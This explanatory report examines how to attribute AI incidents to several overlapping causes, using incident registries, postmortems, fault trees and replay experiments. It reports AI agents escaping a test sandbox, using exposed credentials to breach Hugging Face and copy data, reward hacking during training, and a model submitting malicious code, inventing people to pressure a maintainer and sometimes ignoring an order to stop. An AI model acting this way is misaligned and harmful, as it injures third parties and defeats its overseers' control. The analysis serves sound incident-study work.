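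Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of sources. The results were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that needed approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Under the same calculation as before, only 9% is now attributable to the lack of approval. They warn against relying on these figures too, because the group that needed approval has so few real-world events.

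The adjustment can also hide part of a real effect. If fully autonomous agents cause more harm, more of their records will come from real-world events, and giving every group the same mix will remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Kumar and colleagues say their adjustment is not causal. Both sets of percentages are shares of records, so neither can replace the number of harmful incidents per session.

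Doubtful labels add uncertainty. In 113 of the 487 records, it is debatable whether the agent acted, was only the target, or produced output on which a person acted. Of the 380 records labelled "agent acted", 33% involve real harm. That share could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how one labels the debatable cases, even before allowing for chance. A single source can shift the results almost as much. One security researcher's site supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative agents, none with real harm. Leaving it out raises the share of generative-agent records with real harm from 24% to 31%.

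The registry is even less useful for the two factors in the coding-agent example. How much access the agent's tools had is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources contain no information on whether safeguards held. So nobody could use the registry to count incidents with broad permissions, let alone work out how many incidents those permissions caused. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose both this conflict of interest and the registry's limits.

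The registry is much better at showing which kinds of incident exist. It lists 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every test case, an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database on its own, as Replit's did. This conclusion doesn't require knowing the rate of such failures, because one well-documented incident is enough to prove that a sufficient cause exists, and therefore that a test which can't produce it is incomplete.

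### Separating harm from exposure

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of data on how often AI systems are used the field's most important unsolved measurement problem. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much or reporting more of the harms. Driverless cars are his main exception, because companies and regulators know how far they drive. For example, Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

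Elsewhere, even choosing a denominator is hard. A hospital could count every output of an AI system, every decision for which a clinician consulted it, or every patient whose care involved it, and each choice gives a different rate. The coding-agent company has the same problem. Broad permissions alone triple the number of incidents per session, but if those sessions also contain three times as many commands, the number of incidents per command doesn't change. Whether permissions cause the extra incidents then depends on why the sessions are longer. If users grant broad permissions because they have more work to do, the extra work may be the real cause, but if broad permissions lead the agent to take on more work, the permissions are still responsible for the extra incidents.

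Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework called SORT, which requires analysts to state the denominator before they count anything. The letters stand for the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. Analysts ask how many risk events happen in a given period among subjects with a given opportunity for harm. They estimate the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, then classify the trend. When exposure rises, the trend is "mitigating" if harm per exposure falls and "escalating" if it rises. When exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per exposure rises and "receding" if it falls.

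Their main example concerns conversations that people in the United States have with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. A language model found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The number of individual harms it assigned to them rose from two to at least 10,014, because a few of the later entries summarise the experience of thousands of users.

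For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to their estimate of all weekly American chatbot users, which rises from 34 million at the start of 2024 to 243 million at the end of 2025. Based on OpenAI's figures, they then assumed that 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

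| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm therefore grew more slowly than use, so the trend counts as mitigating. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, 58.6% of their simulations were classified as mitigating, 9.8% were classified as escalating, and the rest were unclassifiable.

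The example shows why a raw count can mislead, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence that chatbots became safer. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by an assumed share of undesirable responses, so the fall in that share from 60% to 33% was an input to the calculation. That input is based on OpenAI's evaluation of its own models, extended to every other chatbot. The figures also count undesirable responses rather than injuries, so they don't show how many people harmed themselves, or how many would have done so without a chatbot.

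SORT doesn't identify causes, and Mengesha and colleagues don't claim that it does. Santoro points out that a hospital's rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision can't show that the AI caused them without a comparison to care without it. But the framework could be extended to causes by estimating the rate of harm separately for each combination of factors. In the original table, 12 in 10,000 coding-agent sessions with broad permissions and no confirmation step destroy a user's files in a month, and the other three rows give the rates for the other combinations. Making these estimates from public data would be very hard, because two factors require four harm estimates and four exposure estimates, and Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify even the overall trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

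### Comparing incidents with ordinary sessions

Epidemiologists often study causes without a full count of everyone exposed. In a *case-control study*, they compare how common each factor is among people with a disease and among a sample of people from the same population who don't have it. The French study of oesophageal cancer used this design.

The coding-agent company could do the same with its 27 incidents and a random sample of 1,000 ordinary sessions. On average, the sample would look like this:

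| Factors present | Incidents | Sampled sessions | Incidents per sampled session | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 500 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Broad permissions only | 6 | 200 | 0.03 | 3 |
| No confirmation step only | 4 | 200 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Both | 12 | 100 | 0.12 | 12 |

The fourth column overstates the true rates because the sample contains only 1% of all sessions, but it inflates every row by the same factor, so the relative risks are still correct. The attributable fractions calculated from them imply that, without broad permissions, two-thirds (4) of the 6 incidents in the second row and five-sixths (10) of the 12 in the last would not have happened, for a total of 14, as before. The company gets this result from 1,000 sessions instead of 100,000, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 27 incidents. Several companies could also pool such samples without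 revealing how many customers they have.

The study would need the same information about ordinary sessions as about incidents. If engineers search every setting after a deletion but rely on a brief log entry for ordinary sessions, they will find broad permissions more often among the incidents because they looked harder there. Recording the settings automatically in every session would avoid this. The company would also have to record how risky each task was, since a case-control study is as vulnerable to confounding as any other comparison of sessions.

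The sampled sessions must also be ones that would have entered the incident list if something had gone wrong. A company with its own logs can easily draw such a sample. For a public database it is close to impossible, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the agent sessions in the world whose failure would have made the news.

### Comparing users with themselves

A *case-crossover study* compares each case with the same person at an earlier time. In 1997 Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used this method to examine the phone records of 699 Toronto drivers who had been in a collision. They compared the minutes before the collision with the same period on an earlier day and found that the risk of a collision was about four times as high during or shortly after a call.

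For a coding agent, the company would compare the session in which a user lost files with that user's previous session. Only users whose settings differed between the two sessions affect the estimate. Suppose that in a year, 20 users had broad permissions only in the session with the incident, and 5 had them only in the session before. The estimated relative risk of losing files with broad permissions, compared with narrower ones, is then 20/5 = 4.

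This design controls for every difference between users that stays constant, such as experience or the kind of company they work for, but not for differences from one day to the next. If people grant broad permissions precisely when they have a dangerous job to do, the job will still distort the result, and so could a change of model between the two sessions. The design also works only for factors that change. It could test the effect of a confirmation step that users switch off for an afternoon, but not the effect of Replit's shared database if that stayed the same across sessions.

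### Mandatory reports and usage data

Reporting laws could fill part of the gap, because they don't depend on journalists. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. But those reports may not arrive in large numbers soon, because an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. California's reporting law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most serious events, and doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

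Better reporting would still supply only incidents, not an analysis of their causes. Mengesha and colleagues note that European reports will go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The EU AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release but specifies no method for analysing the data they collect. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template contains the question "What is the likely cause?", in the singular, and leaves a definitive account of root causes to the final report.

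To calculate attributable fractions, a regulator would have to join the reports to usage data for the same version of the same system. The data would have to show how much of the use involved each combination of factors, because total usage would give only one overall rate. A more modest requirement might work nearly as well. Each report could state whether each factor on a short list was present, absent or unknown, and each company could provide the same information for a random sample of ordinary sessions. The regulator would then have the data for a case-control study covering a whole industry.

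No published study appears to have calculated attributable fractions for several causes of AI incidents, either separately or jointly. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, and the research they mention that compares many incidents covers recurring kinds of harm, risks that developers failed to anticipate and who takes responsibility afterwards. Kumar and colleagues rule out using their registry to estimate causal effects. Attributable fractions can be calculated in a spreadsheet, but the calculation needs data on sessions in which nothing went wrong, and those data are in the logs of the companies that run the systems.

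## How do postmortems separate overlapping causes?

A postmortem is an organisation's own investigation of an incident, usually written up by the engineers who run the system. They have the logs, settings and code changes that public databases lack. They rarely have enough incidents to compare rates, but they can trace the steps by which one event led to the next.

Tracing a mechanism is especially useful for ruling out causes. A fault that existed only on certain servers can't have spoiled an answer from a different server, even if the dates match. Showing that a cause was necessary is harder, since even complete logs don't record what would have happened without it.

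### What European rules ask for

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is "serious" if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list them as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect causes count, a company can't avoid reporting a death by arguing that its system was only one contributor and that a person made the last mistake.

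The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Under its third draft, from 2025, developers would report the "chain of events" behind a serious incident as far as they could reconstruct it. They would also provide a "root cause analysis" covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. Although "root cause" is singular, the analysis was meant to cover several factors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the EU had not, at the time, described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

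### Which records reveal which factors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan wrote that paper partly to fill the gap. They adapt methods from aviation, where investigators look beyond the pilot's error to the supervision and organisation behind it, and they sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | System documentation, change logs, logs from each software component |
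| Contextual factors | An unclear task, excessive access to tools, false or malicious information | The user's requests, the material the agent read, the state and permissions of its tools |
| Cognitive errors | Overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out an action wrongly | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and its actions |

"Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't imply a humanlike mind. An incident can have causes from more than one group. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last link in a chain that starts with system and contextual factors. In the coding-agent example, the missing confirmation step is a system factor, broad permissions are a contextual factor, and the decision to delete the wrong files is a cognitive error. All three could be necessary for the deletion.

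The framework produces hypotheses, and testing them often depends on records. In EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a malicious email could lead Copilot to reveal private data without the user doing anything. From public information alone, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a legitimate request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first error calls for better detection and the second for better training. Copilot's written reasoning might settle the question, though such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

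Many of these records are soon deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store none. An investigator who starts two months after an incident may therefore have only the system documentation, which would make system factors look more important than they were.

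Even complete records may not show which of several simultaneous changes caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI said each "had looked beneficial individually" but together they might have caused the flattery. A change log can list such changes, but investigators still have to test them separately and in combination to identify the cause.

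### Fault trees

The *fault tree* is a standard way for safety engineers to record how causes combine. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The harm goes at the top, and the analyst works downwards by asking what could have produced each event. Conditions that were all required meet at an AND gate, while conditions that would each have been enough alone meet at an OR gate.

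In a fault tree, AND gates represent jointly needed causes and OR gates represent redundant ones. A *minimal cut set* is a set of events that is enough to produce the harm, but would not be if any event were removed. It is essentially what Rothman calls a sufficient cause.

For the coding agent's sessions with both broad permissions and no confirmation step, the tree has four routes to a deletion. The numbers assume that there were no incidents for which either factor alone would have been enough:

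| Route | Needs broad permissions | Needs the missing step | Incidents per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | No | No | 1 |
| Permissions alone | Yes | No | 2 |
| Missing step alone | No | Yes | 1 |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | 8 |

Narrowing the permissions blocks two routes and prevents 2 + 8 = 10 incidents. Adding the step prevents 1 + 8 = 9. These counts give the same attributable fractions as before, 83% and 75%, without dividing the eight incidents in the last row between the causes.

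A fault tree is useful even without numbers. Its gates show whether one repair will be enough, which a manager can't learn from a list of contributing factors. Its main weakness is that it contains only the routes to failure that someone thought of.

### Three bugs in August 2025

The three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 were not confined to Sonnet 4. The dates and models below come from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025):

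| Bug | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, which sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Output corruption, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and errors into code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug, which sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and probably some Sonnet 4 requests | August 25 or 26 to between September 4 and 12 |

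Each bug could spoil an answer on its own, so these causes overlapped mainly in time and in the complaints they produced. In such cases, the sum of each bug's share of affected traffic can be close to the total share affected. Suppose one bug affects 16% of requests and another independently affects 5%. The shares add up to 21%, but at least one bug affects 20.2% of requests, because both affect 0.8%.

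Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for the real bugs, because the company published the share of requests affected only for the routing error. That bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. It is also doubtful that the output corruption and the compiler bug were independent, because both occurred only on Google's TPU chips. A Sonnet 4 request exposed to one was therefore more likely than average to be affected by the other.

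Adding up the share affected by each bug works less well for users than for requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If a second bug had independently affected 30% of users, the shares would total 60%, but only 51% of users would have been affected because some would have encountered both bugs. The platform mattered even more. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

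Three is a reasonable count of the repairs, but there were more than three causes, because two of the bugs also depended on a second cause. The routing error became much more common after August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced traffic between servers. In the worst hour, 16% of requests were misrouted. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 0.8%, the balancing change accounted for (16 − 0.8)/16, or 95%, of that hour's misrouted requests, and the routing error accounted for all of them. The compiler bug had been present for months, but a workaround from December 2024 hid its effects until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

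### Why diagnosis took weeks

The main difficulty was discovering that there were three bugs, and Anthropic gives several reasons why this took time. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had seen problems. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company had no clear way to connect online reports with recent infrastructure changes, so it didn't immediately suspect the load-balancing change.

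On September 9, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found and resolved two bugs, which match the routing error and the compiler bug. Neither was known to affect Opus 4.1, but users were also complaining about that model, and the company said it was still investigating those reports. The September 17 postmortem added the output corruption, which had affected Opus 4.1 for four days in August.

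Once investigators have traced some causes, they can list the complaints those causes could not have produced, such as those about a model, date or platform the causes did not affect. They can then look for another cause of those complaints. This method depends on the causes affecting different requests. If every bug had affected every model on the same days, the first one engineers found would have seemed to explain all the complaints.

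### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its coding and office products, none of which affected customers who used the models directly through the programming interface:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
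| Less reasoning by default, to reduce long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The short-answer instruction is easy to separate from the other two changes because they had ended before it began. But Anthropic says it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". When engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and tested the results, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

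The other two changes were harder to separate because both affected the same models from March 26 to April 7, and most users kept the new default. Suppose that 90% of sessions used less reasoning and that, independently, 10% had the idle-session bug. The shares add up to 100%, but only 91% of sessions would have had at least one problem, and 90% of the sessions with the bug would also have used less reasoning. Adding shares of traffic gives a close estimate of the combined share when both are small, but not when one cause affects almost every session.

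Anthropic published no traffic shares this time, so the actual overlap is unknown. It said that each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule." The schedules did differ, but most of the idle sessions must have been in traffic that another change also affected.

Detection was again slow. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Employees were often using a different version from the public's. Two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the bug's cause took more than a week.

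The two postmortems also show how hard it is to say which missing safeguard let a bug through. After the 2025 bugs, InfoQ quoted the programmer Mike Hearn, who found the apparent lack of unit tests most interesting. In 2026, the idle-session bug got past unit tests, end-to-end tests, and several human and automated code reviews. A test would have caught it only if it had covered a session left idle for an hour and then continued for several turns.

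### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This single event happened only because all of its causes were present together, so it can't be divided among them by share of affected traffic.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents got out of that environment through the software that supplied them with approved code packages, instead of solving the tasks as intended. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and used login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production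 infrastructure and copied private code and data.

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), without knowing who was running the agents involved. It calls two flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets the "root vulnerability". The intruders had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and the other repairs it lists include faster alerting, so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

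Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agents were its own. OpenAI initially concentrated on the models, which it described as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and on the previously unknown flaw that had let them out. Its later technical report gives a fuller explanation, attributing the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from some agents that drew others away from their assigned work.

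OpenAI has unusually good evidence for the first of these. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

If the whole difference is causal, about 91% of the tasks discussed on the message board would not have come up there if they had been as solvable as the rest. This calculation is possible because OpenAI knows how many tasks of each kind there were. However, it does not cover the intrusion, and a task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible.

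It also can't separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of persistence. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason. Hard tasks presumably keep agents working longer, so some of the effect of difficulty comes through persistence.

### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's three causes explain why the agents went looking for a way out, but not why the tests were still running in July. The technical report's chronology is its most useful part for understanding that.

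In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused the package software to fail, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the software offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

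The decisions to continue on June 27 and to resume on July 7 meet the definition of a cause as well as the impossible tasks do. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym for the rest of the month, these agents would not have entered Hugging Face when they did. OpenAI doesn't include these decisions in its "confluence", but it acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

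OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the chronology also suggests that an alert alone would not have prevented the intrusion. People had already received alerts in June and early July, and the tests had continued or resumed. OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts too. Its security and research teams are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

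On July 8, blocking one flaw barely slowed the agents, so the two flaws look like redundant causes of the escape, even though the agents used only one at a time. When a flaw is blocked, a persistent agent can replace it with one that nobody had found before. If there are 100 possible routes and each independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Closing the route that worked barely lowers that chance, although an investigator could correctly write in a postmortem that the agents needed that route on the day.

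### What each company could have changed

Both companies mostly named causes within their own control:

| Contributing factor | Who identified it | Who could most easily have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Very long attempts at a task | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Messages between agents | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Continuing or resuming the tests after warnings | OpenAI, in its chronology | OpenAI |
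| Unknown flaws in the package software | OpenAI | The software's maker, or OpenAI by not relying on it |
| Credentials exposed online | OpenAI | The account holders |
| Flaws in processing datasets | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Slow alerts at weekends | Hugging Face, through its repair | Hugging Face |

This pattern is useful for prevention because Hugging Face can't redesign OpenAI's tests, and its own flaws would have been just as useful to a criminal. The explanations are also compatible, since the intrusion may have needed both the impossible tasks and the flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets.

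The pattern has explanations besides candour, though. On July 16, Hugging Face didn't know about OpenAI's tests, so it could not have named them as a cause. Its fuller timeline, which the link blog skybrian quotes, begins with a stage entirely on other parties' infrastructure. By the time Hugging Face published that timeline, the two companies were working together, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would have been.

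A company can also choose which of the causes under its control to name. "Model persistence" and "impossible tasks" are easier to admit than a decision by staff to let a test continue. "Confluence" sounds like bad luck, but OpenAI's own review found that the underlying habits had developed during training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing their surroundings and copying hidden answers, and they did this more often as training went on. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, instead emphasises the design of the test environment, where software the agents were allowed to use gave them a path to the internet.

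The exposed credentials are the easiest factor to neglect, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face exposed them and the people who did were not writing postmortems. An outside investigator would be more likely to pursue causes that lie outside both companies.

### Is there a root cause?

Many safety researchers would object to Hugging Face's phrase "root vulnerability". In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued that blaming a root cause is fundamentally wrong because serious failures need several faults, none of which is enough without the others. Cook reached the same model as Rothman, but through operating theatres rather than epidemiology.

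A chain of events also has no marked beginning. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause that they know how to fix. A software flaw fits this description very well, better than a decision to keep a test running does. Which cause investigators call the "root" may therefore depend more on their job than on the incident.

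Engineers who still look for a root cause reasonably object that a list of twenty contributing factors gives no practical guidance. OpenAI's plan after the intrusion, for example, contains 34 numbered measures, from stricter network isolation to training models to be more honest, but doesn't rank them. All of them may be worthwhile, but a smaller company that wanted to copy the three most important would have to guess which they are.

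The term "root cause" does little harm when a fault has one clear repair. Anthropic could reasonably call the code that kept deleting Claude's reasoning the root cause of the forgetfulness in those sessions, since correcting it restored the intended behaviour. Even then, the cause depends on which outcome Anthropic is explaining. The faulty code explains why Claude forgot things, but users had the problem for two weeks partly because the tests missed it and the experiments hid it.

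For the Hugging Face intrusion, a better substitute for the root cause is a component that many routes share. Agents exploited different flaws in May, June and July, all in the same package software. After OpenAI blocked one of these flaws in early July, agents escaped again in less than two days. After July 20 the company removed the software from that research environment, which also closed any undiscovered routes through it. Even this software was not strictly necessary for agents to get online, because some had done so in May through a separate web service, which OpenAI also restricted.

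## What does replaying an incident with one factor changed show?

AI companies can often *replay* an incident. If a company has saved the instructions, files and settings from the session, it can put the same model back in the same situation, change one factor and see what happens. This gives it an advantage over epidemiologists, who can't rerun a smoker's last thirty years without cigarettes and have to use other people to estimate the rate of lung cancer without smoking.

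A single replay shows very little because the model samples its output randomly. If the replay goes well, it might have gone well with nothing changed. The company therefore has to run the session many times as it was and many times with the change. The first set of runs gives R₁, the rate with the factor, and the second gives R₀, the rate the same session would have had without it.

Suppose the coding-agent company replays one session in which the agent had broad permissions and no confirmation step and destroyed a user's files. In 100 replays with the same settings, the agent destroys files 60 times. In 100 more with narrow permissions, it destroys them 15 times. The fraction attributable to broad permissions is (60 − 15)/60, or 75%. Differences in how dangerous tasks are can't distort this figure, because every replay uses the same task. But the 75% applies only to this session. The fraction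 for all sessions with both factors was 83%, and to estimate that by replay, the company would have to replay a fair sample of those sessions.

Replays also can't show whether the original run would have ended in a deletion with narrow permissions. Each replay makes new random draws, so the company learns only how often each setting leads to one.

### Running every combination

In a *factorial design*, researchers run every combination of the factors. Two factors need four sets of runs:

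| Deletions per 100 replays | Confirmation step | No confirmation step |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 0 | 15 |
| Broad permissions | 5 | 60 |

The missing step has an attributable fraction of (60 − 5)/60, or 92%, and the joint fraction is 100%. The tests for joint action described earlier show that at least 40 of the 60 deletions needed both factors.

An engineer short of time would start from the incident and undo one factor at a time, which fills every cell except the top left. Skipping that cell would lose little information about this session. It would be a serious mistake with the two redundant software faults, because only the fourth set of runs, with both repaired, shows any improvement.

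Each added factor doubles the number of combinations to test, so five factors need 32 sets of runs and ten need 1,024. Statisticians often save effort by running only some of the combinations, but the usual subsets work only if effects that depend on three or more factors together are rare. That assumption may not hold for incidents, many of which seem to have needed three or four things to go wrong.

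### The July 2026 incident

The most thorough published replays concern a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, of how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so this was a near miss, although everyone involved calls it an incident.

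Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs that went wrong, which completes the table:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The other six models together went wrong in 1 of 79 runs (1.3%). If Mythos 5's runs were otherwise like theirs, 94% of its bad runs can be attributed to the choice of model.

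UK AISI's own explanation has five factors, if open internet access and the lack of live monitoring count separately. Most of them did not vary during the test:

| Contributing factor | Did it vary between runs? |
|---|---|
| The agent kept looking for ways to finish the task | Probably, between models |
| The task was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible | Yes |
| Internet access was open | No |
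| No monitoring watched the runs as they happened | No |
| No instruction told the agent to leave outsiders alone | No |

Comparing runs can't reveal the effect of a factor that never varies, however important it is. UK AISI gave every run open internet access, just as the farmer fed every bird the same yellow corn, so its comparison couldn't show the effect of access. Access was necessary for all ten bad runs, because an agent without a connection can't reach anyone outside. Its share is therefore 100%, and adding the model's 94% gives 194%. An organisation that tested only Mythos 5, with internet access in half the runs, would have attributed the bad runs to internet access.

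The faulty prompt varied across agents, and it was not necessary for the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the information needed to solve the task properly. Live monitoring might not have prevented the first unsanctioned action, but it could have prevented many of the later ones, because the activity went on from July 25 to July 28 and UK AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

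The list also leaves out a factor that UK AISI describes elsewhere as central. UK AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, with the developers' agreement. If those filters would have stopped the agents, their absence was as much a cause as any factor in the table.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run for UK AISI to test whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it misunderstood the situation. It had called the people it targeted "personas" and treated them as characters in the exercise. If a misunderstanding caused the attack, better information should have stopped it.

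Each replay began as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the responses of websites and programs, so no action reached the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues used 16 possible edits, which they call clarifications. Some added a statement that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise or that the attack would affect real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence of a simulation. For each of ten models, the researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 replays per model. They chose the clarifications at random at the levels in between. The models continued the attack in 42% of all replays, counting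 preparation for the attack as continuing it.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, a rate no lower than with none. The fraction attributable to the missing information by itself is therefore about 0%. Twenty-five runs are enough to rule out that a clear statement of the facts would usually have stopped the model at this stage, but they can't rule out a small effect, since a true attack rate of 86% could still produce 25 attacks in 25 runs.

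The word "personas" can't explain the result either. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced it with neutral language in every replay, including those with no clarifications, and Mythos 5 still attacked.

An explicit order was much more effective. When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done to them, it continued in 3 of 25 replays, or 12%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and it is still alarming that the agent ignored the order three times. Given the 16 clarifications, the absence of such an order accounts for 88% of the continued attacks, which supports the fifth factor on UK AISI's list.

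### The missing cell

Järviniemi and colleagues report the order only in combination with all 16 clarifications, so one cell of the factorial design is empty:

| Attack rate | No order | Order not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| No clarifications | about 100% | not reported |
| All 16 clarifications | 100% | 12% |

If the order works just as well alone, the missing rate is also 12%. In that case, the missing information contributed nothing, and the missing order accounts for the whole 88%.

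Suppose instead that the order does nothing without the clarifications, perhaps because the model doesn't apply it to simulated people. The missing rate is then 100%. Supplying either the clarifications or the order alone prevents no attacks, while supplying both prevents 88%. The two omissions would be redundant causes, and averaging over both sequences of removal would give each of them 44%.

| If the order alone gives | Share of missing information | Share of missing order |
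|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0% | 88% |
| 100% | 44% | 44% |

The first case is more likely, because the added section also says the maintainers are real people. But 25 more replays would have answered the question, and the answer matters to anyone who plans to rely on a one-line prohibition.

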